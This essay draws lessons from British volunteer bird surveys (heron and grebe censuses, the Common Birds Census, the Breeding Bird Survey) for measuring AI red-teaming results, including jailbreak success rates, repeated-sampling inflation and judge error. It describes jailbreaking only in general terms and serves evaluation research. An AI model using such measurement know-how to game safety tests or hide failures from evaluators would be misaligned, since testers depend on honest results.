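# What volunteer bird surveys can teach distributed AI red-teaming

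## What volunteer surveys and AI red-teaming measure

In volunteer bird recording, unpaid birdwatchers send their sightings to an organisation that turns them into maps, arrival dates and population trends. Greenwood (2007), in *Citizens, science and bird conservation*, traces the first large collaborative survey to Finland in 1749, when a professor in Turku began collecting the arrival dates of spring migrants. The British Trust for Ornithology (BTO) has run such surveys in Britain since the 1930s. Testing AI models with volunteers is much newer. Since 2023, organisers have invited large groups of people to talk to chatbots and report what goes wrong.

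Volunteer bird surveys and distributed AI red-teaming both collect reports from many people with different skills and different amounts of time, which makes the results hard to interpret. A thousand sightings of a bird may mean that the bird is common or that many people were looking. Similarly, a thousand reports of harmful chatbot answers may mean that the chatbot often gives such answers or that many people were trying to get them.

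### Volunteers and their data

Citizen science is research in which unpaid members of the public gather or analyse data, usually following an organising body's design. Greenwood defines amateurs as people who contribute for love of the subject rather than for payment, and notes that most have no formal qualification but have learned what they need through long experience in the field. He does not count "surveys" as science if their real purpose is to raise awareness or collect addresses for fund-raising, because nobody planned them to produce publishable results.

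How much an analyst can do with volunteers' data depends largely on how much of the method the organiser fixed in advance. In a structured survey, the organiser fixes nearly everything. The Breeding Bird Survey, as BTO's *Survey design* describes it, gives each volunteer a 1-km square picked at random. The volunteer plans a route of two roughly parallel 1-km lines across the square and walks them on two mornings, one between April and mid-May and the other at least four weeks later. The volunteer records every bird seen or heard, its distance from the line, the weather, and the start and finish times.

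Unstructured data lie at the other extreme. Someone out for a walk sees an owl and sends in the species, the place, the date and their name. Such records are easy to make and cover species that formal surveys miss. But Broughton and Pocock point out in *The opportunities for semistructured and effort recording* that an analyst cannot tell a casual glance from a long search by an expert. People also choose what to report. *Large-bodied birds are over-represented in unstructured citizen science data* compares two recording platforms and finds the bias its title describes.

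Semi-structured data come from volunteers who choose where and when to search but record their method and their effort (the amount of searching behind their reports). The best-known bird example is eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and its partners launched in 2002. A birdwatcher can enter the start and end times and the distance walked, and tick a box to confirm that the list includes every species they noticed. Without the tick, readers of the data can't tell whether the observer didn't find a missing species or just didn't write it down. Broughton and Pocock call this approach "effort recording" and keep "semi-structured" for schemes with a simple fixed protocol, such as the one-hour garden count that about a million people in Britain carry out for the RSPB, a bird conservation charity. *Improving big citizen science data* (Callaghan, Rowley and colleagues, 2019) uses the term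 more broadly and classes eBird as semi-structured.

More structure gives better data from fewer people. It also costs money. Broughton and Pocock cite an estimate of £150,000 to £250,000 a year for some of the larger British schemes.

### What a red-teamer does

AI red-teaming means probing an AI system for harmful, false or otherwise unwanted behaviour. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. Cold War simulations kept the colours, and from the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems by acting as attackers.

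There is still no agreement on what AI red-teaming should include or how to assess its results. Majumdar and colleagues object that most of it tests a finished model in isolation, whereas older red-teaming questioned a whole plan before anyone carried it out. They also repeat a worry that some red-teaming is done more for show than to reduce risk, which is similar to Greenwood's complaint about surveys that are not science.

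Specialists do some of this work and software does some. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a third, public form, in which ordinary people test a system under controlled conditions. These testers need no expertise in attacking software. Organisers want them because they may run into failures that specialists would not think to look for, such as those in a language or cultural setting the specialists do not know.

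A red-teaming session usually begins with instructions, rules of engagement and a policy that defines a failure, meaning an output or action that breaks the rule under test. The volunteer opens a chat with the model and tries to cause a failure, often over several turns, by rephrasing a request, role-playing or asking what a normal user might ask. When an answer seems to break the rule, the volunteer submits the exchange, typically with a note on what is wrong. Another person or a program then judges whether it counts as a failure.

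The organiser therefore receives something close to a casual bird record. Testers may never report the conversations in which nothing went wrong, and unless the organiser logs them, no one can know how much searching it took to find the failures.

### Reports, detection and effort

The same arithmetic applies to both kinds of report:

expected reports = what is there × detection probability × effort

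For birds, "what is there" is the number of birds present, detection probability is the chance that one visit records any given bird, and effort is the number of visits. Ecologists have long used a shorter form, which Anderson wrote as c = pN in a 2001 paper quoted in *On Indices of Population Abundance*. Here c is the raw count, N is the number of animals and p is the probability of detecting each one. Anderson complained that many ecologists report c as if it were N, which works only if p stays constant across times, places and observers.

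For an AI model, "what is there" is the average number of failures per conversation, for the kinds of conversations testers hold. Detection probability is the chance that a tester who meets a failure recognises and reports it. Effort is the number of conversations. Suppose that model A fails in 2% of conversations and model B in 6%, and that testers report half of the failures they meet. If volunteers hold 10,000 conversations with A and 2,000 with B, the organiser should expect about 100 reports on A and 60 on B, so B would look safer by number of reports even though it fails three times as often.

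A raw total is the product of three numbers, and many combinations give the same product, so the total doesn't measure how many birds there are or how safe a model is. *Identifying, reducing, and communicating uncertainty in community science*, a paper on alien species, points out that in wildlife counts, a few animals that observers detect easily can give the same count as many animals that they mostly miss.

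The analogy is imperfect because a bird is in the wood whether or not anyone looks for it, while a chatbot's failure appears only in response to a prompt. A tester's skill therefore affects both how many failures occur and how many are recognised.

One of Greenwood's two examples of how uneven effort affects bird records is the Bearded Tit, a small reedbed bird. In western Poland, systematic observations of it peak strongly in early October, but casual sightings peak a month later, which coincides with a national holiday and special waterbird counts, when more people are out looking. Anyone with only the casual records would get the timing of the birds' movements wrong by a month.

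His other example concerns rare birds in Britain, 40% of which are first found on a Saturday or Sunday. If people searched equally every day, the figure would be about 29%, so a weekend day yields about two-thirds more first finds than a weekday. The gap is smaller in areas where birdwatchers are also active during the week, as expected if it results from when people search rather than when birds arrive. A burst of failure reports during a public red-teaming weekend may likewise reflect more testing rather than more failures.

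An obvious remedy is to divide by effort. Organisers of the Southern African Bird Atlas asked birdwatchers for complete lists and used the proportion of lists that included a species, instead of the number of records, as an index of how common it was. Doubling the number of lists then doesn't make a bird look twice as common. The equivalent in red-teaming is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing a failure.

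Dividing by effort helps only if the unit of effort is the same throughout. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Some studies send each harmful request once, while others send it many times and count a success if any reply is harmful. If a single try works with probability q, at least one of K tries works with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. A request that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

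The number 392 comes from a real comparison, in which a method's designers reported a success rate of 89% for it and 31% for a rival. They had drawn 392 replies per request for their own method but only one for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times to Llama 2, an older model from Meta. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests and model, using a single try per request and a somewhat different judge.

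Dividing by effort also depends on conditions that fisheries scientists know well, because they often treat the catch per unit of fishing as a measure of the stock. According to Radovich, this assumes that fish are spread evenly over the area, that boats fish it at random, and that each unit of effort is independent of the others. Radovich thought most fisheries meet none of these conditions. Red-teamers hardly meet them either, because they go where they expect a model to fail and copy tricks that worked for someone else.

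### Discovery and estimation

Whether any of this matters depends on the organiser's aim. That aim may be discovery, which means finding out whether a failure exists, or estimation, which means measuring how common it is and whether it is becoming more common.

A single report is enough for discovery if it is genuine. One well-documented record of a rare bird proves that the species reached Britain, and one transcript of a chatbot giving dangerous advice proves that it can do so. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. Uneven effort does little harm here and may help, since people who search in likely places find more. Schwartz and colleagues suggest letting testers learn from each other's finds, which helps discovery but destroys the independence that an estimate needs. The main danger in discovery is a false report,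 so the most important control is checking each record.

Estimating how often a failure occurs requires records of the searches that found nothing as well as those that found the failure. When Breeding Bird Survey volunteers do not record a species in a square that year, BTO enters a zero, and the trend depends on those zeros as much as on the counts. An estimate also needs a stated population, which for the survey is every 1-km square in the national grid. For a chatbot, it might be all the conversations that ordinary users hold in a month or all the attacks that a determined criminal would try, and the two would give very different rates. A 30% success rate among red-team attempts does not mean that 30% of users, or even 1%, will encounter the failure.

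In Schwartz and colleagues' scheme, red-teaming identifies failures and field testing determines how far those failures occur in regular use. In field testing, hundreds or thousands of people use a system more or less normally over several sessions. Dividing the work this way seems right to me as a default for volunteers too, though a red-teaming event with a fixed protocol and a full log could support some estimates about the attacks it covered.

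### Random error and bias

Having enough volunteers solves only one of these problems, random error. Random error is the scatter that comes from chance, such as which birds happened to sing that morning or which reply the model happened to generate. It shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. Bias pushes results in the same direction each time, and more observations of the same kind don't reduce it.

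If a model fails in 10% of conversations and testers recognise only half of the failures, their estimate will centre on 5%. With 100 conversations, its standard error, the usual measure of random scatter, is about 2 percentage points, large enough that a careful analyst would hesitate to rule out 10%. With 10,000 conversations, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, but the estimate still centres on half the true rate.

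Uneven effort is one source of bias. Isaac and Pocock's *Bias and information in biological records* (2015) lists four in volunteer wildlife data: recording that varies over time, patchy coverage of places, unequal effort per visit, and differences in how easy species are to detect. Mistaken reports are another source, and the simple identity leaves them out because it counts only true finds. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two models both fail in exactly half of attempts, and a judge correctly assesses 80% of each model's outputs. The judge misses more real failures for one model and raises more false alarms for the other, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, a gap that more attempts would not close.

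Analysts can correct for some biases afterwards, including differences between observers, if they know who observed and for how long. But Callaghan and colleagues stress that no statistical method adds information that nobody collected.

Bias does less damage when an organiser wants only a trend, and detection and effort stay the same from year to year. A count that falls by a third then means that the number of birds has fallen by a third, even if observers always miss most of them. This is why the Breeding Bird Survey sends people back to the same squares, along the same lines, in the same weeks. An AI tester could likewise repeat one protocol on each new version of a model, but detection may still change between versions. Reports will drop if the new version makes fewer mistakes, and also if it makes mistakes just as often but they are harder for volunteers to spot.

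## How the British Trust for Ornithology organised its observers

Breeding Bird Survey volunteers walk the same lines every year because earlier organisers had learned the problems with letting people count however they like. The BTO grew out of a few surveys between 1927 and 1931, when Britain had no national body to run them.

### Counting around Oxford

The first of these surveys came out of the Oxford Ornithological Society, whose aims from its foundation in 1921 included scientific accuracy, more skilful observers and joint fieldwork, according to its *The Chronological History of the Society*. Max Nicholson, a young journalist who had already counted House Sparrows in Kensington Gardens by himself, came to Oxford in 1926 to read history. According to Greenwood's obituary, *Max Nicholson* (BTO News, 2003), he at first stayed away from the society because he thought its members had no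 interest in serious ornithology. He relented, and in 1927 he started the Oxford Bird Census through the society.

*Vanishing Peregrines*, a history of post-war birdwatching, describes how census workers divided an area on a map into equal squares and counted the breeding birds in each, usually as pairs, nests or singing males.

Alongside the census, Nicholson organised a count of nesting Rooks in the Oxford district in 1927 and 1928. Farmers blamed Rooks for eating grain and some wanted to reduce the population, but very little was known about its size. Nicholson and B. D. Nicholson published a preliminary report in the *Journal of Ecology* in 1930. BTO's *Rook Sample Areas 1927-1933* names the organisers of this count and of three similar ones elsewhere, but does not give the number of observers. Two of the four counts apparently never led to a report.

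In 1932 another Oxford ornithologist, W. B. Alexander, published bird counts from a farm of about 300 acres. The counts covered individual birds in five winters and nests in three summers. The BTO later reviewed old surveys to see which were repeatable. Its assessor visited the site, found what appeared to be a caravan park in place of the farm, and judged the methods "not very rigorous". The paper did not explain how the winter counts were made, so a new count could not safely be compared with the old one.

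### Herons and grebes

In 1928 Nicholson tried a national count of the Grey Heron, a large bird that nests in colonies, often at sites it has used for decades. Harry Witherby, the editor of *British Birds*, put a form and a postcard into every copy of the February issue and asked readers to return them. The organisers also advertised in *The Naturalist* and *The Field*. Observers were to count the nests at heronries in April and May. According to Great British Life, they found 3,800.

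BTO's *Heronries Census* lists 32 drawers of observers' cards but does not give the number of people who took part in 1928. The results appeared as a report in *British Birds*. Tucker noted that the report recommended that three counties keep up an annual count. Readers could challenge individual entries. *The History of Essex Heronries* mentions one that Nicholson agreed to mark as doubtful, with square brackets, after a discussion in the magazine.

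Nobody formally ran the census in the years just after 1928, but observers kept sending in counts, and it gradually became annual. It reached its 98th year in 2025. Observers counted different colonies in different years, so BTO could not simply compare total nest counts. For decades it used only colonies with counts in two successive years. If those colonies held 2,000 nests in the first year and 2,100 in the second, the index rose by 5%, regardless of how many other colonies observers had reported on. A reanalysis in 2004 replaced this with a statistical method that also uses colonies with only occasional counts.

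The heron database also has separate codes for colonies that have died out, colonies that are occupied but uncounted, and colonies for which there is no information. Recording all three as zero would make herons appear to vanish from colonies that volunteers had simply not visited.

Observers had more to do in the Great Crested Grebe enquiry of 1931, which Tom Harrisson and Phil Hollom ran with the support of *British Birds*. BTO's *Great Crested Grebe 1931* explains that they picked this bird partly because it was conspicuous and unmistakable, which made it unusually suitable for amateurs. It also lived only on fairly large lakes, so the organisers could aim to have someone visit every stretch of water over four acres in England and Wales. Red-team organisers can't plan the same coverage, because nobody can list all the places where a chatbot might fail.

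More than 1,300 observers took part. Harrisson and Hollom recruited them through newspapers, angling journals and a BBC appeal at the start of the news, and wrote directly to landowners, taxidermists, town clerks and clergy with lakes in their parishes. In a letter to *The Spectator* titled *Great Crested Grebe* (1931), they asked especially for help in Scotland and south-east England.

Each volunteer received a questionnaire asking for:

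- the exact location of each lake, the number of breeding pairs and the date of the count
- the year when grebes first colonised it, and the number of pairs in earlier years
- any lake that looked suitable but had never held breeding grebes, with possible reasons
- whether the local population was rising, falling or stable

Because of the third question, the organisers received reports of absence as well as presence. Nicholson, for example, sent in a form for Knebworth Park Lake in Hertfordshire, where he found no Great Crested Grebes, only Dabchick (a smaller grebe) and Moorhen.

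The observers found between 1,154 and 1,161 breeding pairs in England and Wales, on 489 sites, and reported another 138 sites as deserted. Scotland had about 80 pairs. *British Birds* published the results in four parts in 1932, with a fifth on Scotland. The new BTO responded to the droughts of 1933 and 1934 with a sample count rather than another full census. BTO's *Great Crested Grebe 1935* describes this count, which covered areas that had held 45% of the 1931 population. The smaller survey was possible because the full census had shown where the birds were.

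### Nicholson's programme

Nicholson set out what he wanted from birdwatchers in *The Art of Bird Watching*, which BTO dates to 1931 and *Vanishing Peregrines* to 1932. He had no patience with the birdwatcher who "rambles about the countryside until chance puts something in his way". Shooting UK's *What fieldsports and conservation have in common* takes this phrase from a later history. He wanted observers to write down in a notebook what a bird did as soon as it happened, with the time and the weather, add sketches and rough maps, and later copy the notes into a loose-leaf book or card index.

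He recommended that census observers mark out the squares on Ordnance Survey maps at six inches to the mile. They would then send their records to a central clearing-house, which would also direct the work of a national society of birdwatchers. He regarded birdwatchers who were not organised as disorganised rather than independent.

Earlier collectors had shown why a clearing-house needed to do more than receive records. In North America, the schoolteacher W. W. Cooke began asking people for the arrival dates of migrant birds in the 1880s and had 600,000 cards by 1910. Cards kept arriving until the 1930s, but Greenwood notes that by then nobody was preparing them for publication.

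Nicholson wrote in 1931 that the state ran the clearing-house for research in the United States, Hungary and the Netherlands. He thought the British would not like that and wanted a centre "not imposed from above but built up from below". BTO's *Our history and archives* traces the organisation to a meeting in February 1932. Nicholson coined the name British Trust for Ornithology, which was first used in 1933, and an appeal for money appeared in *The Times* that July. Witherby made the largest difference by selling his collection of bird skins to the British Museum and giving the new organisation £1,400 from the sale.

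By 1935 the BTO had undertaken 12 projects, but central organisation did not guarantee good data. Greenwood says the organisers of some early projects had not laid down clear protocols, so they received a mass of incompatible records that they could not interpret. A 1940s enquiry into nest sanitation required such intensive work that very few people joined, and it reached no conclusions. Greenwood also warns against letting observers describe habitats in their own words, because analysts then can't compare the descriptions. Free-text notes on what is wrong with a chatbot's answer would probably cause the same difficulty.

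### The paid secretary and the regional network

Until 1948 the BTO had no full-time paid secretary. By then many more people wanted to take part. During the war, servicemen stuck at remote airfields and radar stations had taken up birdwatching because there was little else to do, and hundreds came home wanting to continue. Nicholson (1980) recalls in *Co-operative ornithology and conservation in Western Europe* that some experienced ornithologists feared ignorant newcomers would swamp the subject and wanted to keep them out. The BTO's leaders decided to train the newcomers instead.

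Nicholson, who chaired BTO from 1947 to 1949, rushed through the changes with his colleagues. They doubled the subscription and appointed Bruce Campbell as secretary, despite being told that BTO could not afford one. They also set up a network of Regional Representatives, volunteers who act for BTO in their own area.

A paid secretary could keep the work going when an unpaid organiser would have had to stop and earn a living. Nicholson later advised Americans planning a similar body that relying on volunteers for everything takes up talented people's time with routine chores. Greenwood estimated that volunteers on a typical BTO project still put in 10 to 30 times as many hours as the paid organisers.

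Observers could deal with a Regional Representative they knew. One birdwatcher told researchers that his local representative could sell even "the most horrendous survey" to the bird club. Experienced local people can also run informal training, and they may notice an implausible record that would look ordinary to someone in an office in another county. Nicholson advised the Americans to give such people real responsibility and ask them to account for it regularly but not too often, because he thought too much co-ordination dampened enthusiasm.

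BTO had more than 2,000 members by 1951. The new structure was not the only reason, because interest in birds was growing anyway and James Fisher's popular *Watching Birds* carried a BTO membership form on its back cover. But BTO had absorbed the newcomers without lowering its aims, which the sceptics had doubted it could do.

### The dispute with bird protection

Nicholson had begun his career by attacking bird protectors. In *Birds in England*, published before he went to Oxford, he criticised their policies and wrote that all bird lovers must hope that the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) would "pull itself together". The evidence does not fully support the claim that the protection movement opposed the scientification of birdwatching, its conversion from a pastime into organised research.

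In his obituary of Nicholson, Greenwood says only that the RSPB "seems to have been suspicious of science" at the time. Looking back in 1980, Nicholson wrote that the movement had "little understanding of or contact with any kind of research", which describes indifference more than resistance. Both men were leading figures in the BTO, so both accounts come from the same side.

The protectors had reasons for their priorities. *Pioneers of Conservation* (Clarke, 2004) describes the clergyman Francis Orpen Morris, who wrote popular bird books and was among those aware that the growing enthusiasm for natural history harmed wildlife. From 1857 he worked to organise England's first bird protection society. By the 1930s, Nicholson explains, protection bodies had very little money and spent it on laws, on educating the young, and on watchers who guarded rare birds from disturbance and egg-collectors.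 He thought these measures had probably saved the Red Kite and the Great Skua from extinction in Britain.

The grebe enquiry also supports the protectors' faith in legislation. Hunters killed so many grebes for their plumes that only about 42 pairs remained in England by 1860, and the BTO credits the Protection Acts of 1870 to 1880 with the recovery. People could see that the shooting had to stop without a national census. Some protectors probably also distrusted ornithologists because of practices such as egg collecting. The host of the Oxford society's inaugural meeting exhibited his egg collection there.

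Historians have mostly focused on birdwatching's place in British culture rather than on a quarrel over science. *Vanishing Peregrines* reports that Helen Macdonald (2002) and Mark Toogood (2011) both compare BTO's recruitment of amateurs with other networks of observers. The closest parallel is Mass-Observation, the project studying the British public's behaviour that Harrisson helped to found after his work on grebes. Both historians also connect the new ornithology with a growing pride in British wildlife. On this reading, organised birdwatching belonged to a modern, planned idea of Britain that was in tension with an older, rural one. This tension existed throughout birdwatching, so it does not show that the RSPB set out to keep science away from birds.

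Some of the hostility came from scientists. In 1954 Peter Hartley, a clergyman and professional ornithologist, called birdwatching without a scientific purpose "lazy, incompetent and slovenly", according to Smithsonian Magazine. Denis Summers-Smith, an amateur who became Britain's leading expert on sparrows, criticised Hartley for this.

The RSPB turned to research when the Peregrine Falcon population collapsed in the 1950s and 1960s. Pigeon-racers had called for fewer Peregrines, but volunteers doing fieldwork for surveys in 1961 and 1962 found only about half as many as people believed there had been in the 1930s. The earlier figure did not come from a formal survey, but the decline was clear enough to help bring in controls on the pesticides responsible. A law against shooting could not have solved the problem, because the cause was a poison that nobody had identified. *Vanishing Peregrines*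 describes the episode as central to the RSPB's move towards campaigns based on research, and the RSPB now employs its own conservation scientists. Nicholson later served as the RSPB's president.

### Play as a source of data

The sociologist Stefan Bargheer gives a different explanation of why British birdwatchers produced so much data, which Philipp Boersch-Supan summarises in a BTO review of Bargheer's 2018 book, *Moral Entanglements*. Bargheer argues that the British protected birds because they enjoyed collecting as a game and wanted to keep playing it. They first collected skins and eggs, and later sightings and photographs. BTO's surveys are the prime example of how the game also produced knowledge. In Germany, by contrast, people protected birds because they were useful for eating agricultural pests, and this justification fell away when farming became industrial. Bargheer's *The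 Sociology of Morality as Ecology of Mind* (2018) draws a similar contrast from attempts to agree international bird protection laws around 1900.

Boersch-Supan finds the account of the collecting game convincing but has several objections. Economic arguments for conservation are still common, since current policy often refers to the services that nature provides. Bargheer also looks almost entirely at people who already take part in conservation, so his conclusion that enjoyment draws people in may hold only for them. The contrast between playful Britons and economically minded Germans may be a stereotype. Boersch-Supan points to an industry, evidently game shooting, that still divides British birds into useful and harmful ones.

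The BTO's early work supports the last objection. The BTO says much of it dealt with questions that mattered to farmers and fruit-growers, such as birds' destruction of flowers and buds. In wartime, its members studied the pellets birds cough up to find out whether the birds were eating grain or insects. Bargheer treats such questions about pests as typically German. Although play may well explain why people volunteered, it doesn't explain what the organisers asked them to find out.

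### Who runs the network

Someone also had to be in charge of the observers. In *Citizen science beyond invited participation*, Mahr and Dickel (2019) contrast amateurs who run their own research with those whom professionals invite to help. Their historical example is a large birdwatching project of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, in which amateurs built and governed the network themselves, in opposition to the elitism of gentlemen scientists. They argue that most digital citizen science today keeps the division between experts and lay people, even when its organisers speak of autonomy.

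Amateurs and professionals run the BTO together. Amateurs founded it, and its members elect the governing body that employs the professional staff. The staff write the instructions and analyse the results, and Greenwood admits that volunteers can come to feel like cogs in a machine. He still thinks the arrangement works better than either group working alone.

Complete autonomy kept much good fieldwork on birds of prey out of national estimates. Local groups often count breeding pairs and ring chicks to a high standard, but many have been unwilling to give up their independence and adopt a common protocol. Some also fear that a central organisation would leak nest sites to people who persecute the birds. Even in Scotland, where such groups cover the whole country, setting up a joint scheme took long negotiations.

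Public red-teaming is usually the invited kind, because the organiser chooses the model, the rules and the scoring. The organiser can therefore easily impose a common protocol, but volunteers have no say over what happens to their reports unless the organiser gives them one.

### Independence from campaigners and government

Greenwood argues for independence because conservation is politically controversial. If an organisation decides its policy first and then commissions research to support it, the research will be biased. Even unbiased research is of little use if decision-makers suspect that campaigners shaped it. He therefore wants the body that gathers the data to be separate from campaigners and government, but in regular contact with them so that it studies questions that matter.

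He particularly dislikes government agencies running volunteer surveys directly. The agency could cut the funding or suppress an embarrassing result, and some volunteers would refuse to work for it. In many countries a conservation charity runs both research and campaigns, but research may lose out when money is short because members tend to prefer direct action. An AI company that recruits unpaid evaluators, keeps their transcripts and decides what to publish would have much the same power as a government agency to suppress embarrassing results.

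Paid staff can be just as biased as volunteers, especially if their employer has a policy to defend, and they are easier to silence. In 1994 the US Congress tried and failed to stop the National Biological Survey from using volunteers' data, on the grounds that volunteers would probably have an environmentalist agenda. Greenwood accepts that many volunteers take part because they want to help birds, and he calls it naive to say that they have no motives.

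An organisation can be independent in this sense and still have connections. Nicholson left the senior civil service to direct the Nature Conservancy, the government's conservation body, and under him the Conservancy began a series of contracts with BTO, which he had founded. Greenwood thinks BTO can reasonably take money from many sources, provided that none of them puts pressure on the results and the balance among them is visible. He also thinks it should make information available to everyone, including developers its volunteers dislike, though usually as a proper analysis rather than as raw records that outsiders may misread.

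The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Greenwood observes that the countries with the most volunteer ornithology per person, such as Britain and the Netherlands, have member-run organisations, but those countries also differ from others in many other ways. He acknowledges that his views on organisation come from talking to colleagues, not from proper social science. The argument about suppression seems stronger to me than the one about participation, because it depends only on who controls publication.

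### Surveys whose real purpose is publicity

Greenwood's objection to "surveys" that are really publicity or fund-raising also concerns trust. Their organisers present them to participants as research, which makes participants and the public think less of citizen science as a whole.

Publicity can serve a real survey. Harrisson and Hollom used the BBC, *The Times* and the angling press to find people who knew about grebes, and they published what those people told them. Other aims can also divert a real survey from its purpose. Greenwood gives the example of a funder interested in education who has the methods changed to help participants learn, at the expense of the data.

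## From chosen plots to random squares in British bird counts

One of the Nature Conservancy's contracts with BTO paid for the Common Birds Census, which ran from 1962 to 2000 after a pilot in 1961. Farmers were using more chemicals and removing hedgerows, and nobody knew what this was doing to common birds. BTO traces the scheme to the same worries that prompted Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book about pesticides.

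Volunteers in the census chose their own plots. In 1994 the BTO began replacing the census with the Breeding Bird Survey, which sends volunteers to squares picked at random.

### Mapping territories

Between 250 and 300 volunteers took part in the census. A typical plot was 70 hectares of farmland or 20 hectares of woodland, and the volunteer visited it ten times between mid-March and late June. BTO's 1983 instructions, *An Introduction to the CBC*, left the volunteer very little else to decide.

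On each visit the volunteer walked the whole plot with a large-scale map and marked every bird once, using standard codes. CH meant a Chaffinch, and a circle around the code meant it was singing. If two Chaffinches sang at the same time, the volunteer joined their codes with a dotted line to show staff that there were two males. BTO banned playing recorded calls to make birds respond, and it discouraged intensive nest searches. The number of visits could differ by no more than one from year to year. Volunteers noted their start and finish times so that staff could check that effort had stayed the same.

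After the season, volunteers copied their marks onto a separate map for each species and replaced the species code with a letter for the visit. A Chaffinch recorded on the seventh visit became a G. A male that held a territory all spring might appear as a cluster of letters, such as B, D, E and G, along one stretch of hedge.

The volunteers then posted their maps to BTO, where a few trained analysts drew a ring around each cluster and counted it as one territory. If there were nine or more visits, a cluster needed records from at least three of them. At least ten days had to separate the earliest record from the latest, which helped to exclude birds only passing through. The analysts put birds joined by a dotted line into different clusters, unless they were probably a pair or young birds. They conferred on difficult maps, and BTO regularly tested whether they were consistent with each other.

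Repeated visits made up for much of what volunteers missed. Suppose a volunteer has a 50% chance of recording a particular male on each visit, independently of the other visits. The chance of recording him on at least three of ten visits is about 95%, compared with about 99% for a volunteer with a 60% chance per visit. After ten visits, the two volunteers would therefore find nearly the same number of territories, despite their considerable difference in skill.

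BTO compared each plot with the same plot a year earlier, much as it did with heronries, and combined the changes into an index for each species. Many indices go back to 1962, but for most species BTO set the 1966 value at 100. The Stock Dove's index of 620 in 1982 therefore meant that there were about 6.2 times as many territories as in 1966, not that Stock Doves were more common than other birds.

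When birdwatchers noticed in 1969 that Whitethroats had become scarce, the census measured a fall of 71% on farmland and 65% in woodland. Researchers later traced the fall to drought in West Africa, where the birds spend the winter. According to BTO's *Common Birds Census*, the volunteers' work also gave the earliest warning of steep declines in the Skylark and the Willow Tit.

### Do analysts agree on the same maps?

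BTO tested the method in 1977 on 28.7 hectares of grassland, scrub and beechwood in the Chiltern Hills. Three people working alone and one pair each did a full ten-visit census. Three BTO analysts then interpreted all four sets of maps without consulting each other. The full report is O'Connor and Marchant's *A field validation of some Common Birds Census techniques* (1981), and the main results also appear in O'Connor's *The Influence of Observer and Analyst Efficiency in Mapping Method Censuses* (1981).

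The totals depended much more on who had walked the plot than on who had interpreted the maps. The observers' average totals ran from 249 to 300 territories, a range of 18.8%, while the analysts' ran from 270 to 274, a range of 1.4%.

Other researchers had found much less agreement. Svensson gave the same set of maps to 58 ornithologists, and their estimates for the six species had coefficients of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average) of 16% to 36%. More experienced people did no better. In a 1975 study, Best sent maps of Field Sparrows to five ecologists who knew the site and had used the method in their own research. O'Connor lists this study too among those that found major differences.

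O'Connor's explanation is that BTO had trained its three analysts to apply the same rules. They also had habitat maps, which Svensson's ornithologists complained of lacking. Combining the counts for all species probably made the analysts look more consistent than they were, because one analyst's extra Robin can cancel out a missing Wren. *Analyst and Observer Variability in Density Estimates from Spot Mapping* describes a later American test in which seven people each mapped one of two forest plots and then interpreted everyone's maps. Analysts, observers or both differed significantly in 71% of the statistical tests, and the totals varied less than the figures for single species. Even experts judging chatbot transcripts will probably disagree in the same way unless the organiser trains them on shared rules and examples.

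Differences between observers distort a trend less, provided the same person returns to the same plot. When the Chiltern observers repeated their censuses in 1978, their estimates of the change in 21 species agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's coefficient of concordance of 0.64 (0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

None of this shows how many of the birds present the observers found. For that, BTO cites a 1965 study by Snow, who compared mapping with nest searches and concluded that mapping gave a good measure of the true breeding population for 70% of species.

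### Plots that volunteers chose

BTO tried to influence where people counted. It asked for farmland that was typical of the local countryside and less than 10% woodland, and it refused new plots in parks, conifer plantations and farmland areas smaller than 40 hectares. Volunteers could choose within these limits, and may well have preferred places with plenty of birds.

The workload narrowed the sample further. Ten visits took roughly 20 to 40 hours a year, not counting time spent copying maps, so only very committed people joined. Most plots were in the south and east of England, where most birdwatchers lived. There were few in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the census covered uplands and towns poorly.

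Fuller, Marchant and Morgan examined the farmland plots in 1985. According to the BTO's summary, the plots were representative of lowland types of land throughout England, except in the extreme north and south-west, and closely matched the agricultural statistics for southern and eastern Britain. This is good evidence that the volunteers had not chosen unusual kinds of farming, but weaker evidence that their plots had typical birds, because a birdwatcher choosing between two farms with the same crops may still pick the one with thicker hedges. The study covered only farmland, so it could not settle whether the woodland plots were typical.

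A preference for good sites distorts a trend only if numbers change differently on good and poor sites. If numbers fall by 20% on both good and poor farmland, a sample of good farms will show the right trend. But if birds abandon poor farmland first, volunteers on good farms will notice the decline late. The census data could not show which was happening, because they included no counts from the farms that volunteers had passed over.

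### How the Breeding Bird Survey picks its squares

The Breeding Bird Survey uses stratified random sampling, which means dividing an area into parts and choosing sites at random within each. According to BTO's *Breeding Bird Survey*, the UK contains about 254,000 1-km squares, which BTO divides into 83 regions. The number of squares BTO picks in a region depends on how many BTO members live there. The original target was about 2,500 squares, or 1% of the total.

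Drawing squares by region gives more people a square within reach. A single national draw would have put many squares in places with hardly any birdwatchers, and willing people in crowded counties would have had none nearby. Freeman, Noble and colleagues (2002) add in *Modelling bird population changes using data from the Common Birds Census* that BTO set a minimum number of squares for regions with few potential volunteers. BTO also asks local organisers to hand out squares in the random order in which they were drawn, so that organisers don't offer only the attractive ones.

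The volunteer makes a preliminary visit to record the habitat and settle the route, then counts on two mornings along the two fixed lines, each divided into five 200-metre sections. The volunteer records every bird as within 25 metres of the line, between 25 and 100 metres away, more than 100 metres away, or in flight. A count takes about 90 minutes.

The distance bands help analysts estimate how many birds volunteers miss. The nearest band is 50 metres wide, counting both sides of the line, and the middle band is 150. If birds are evenly spread and volunteers find them all, they should record three times as many in the middle band. Suppose they record 60 Wrens in each band. If they found every Wren in the nearest band, there should be about 180 in the middle one, so they missed about two-thirds of those.

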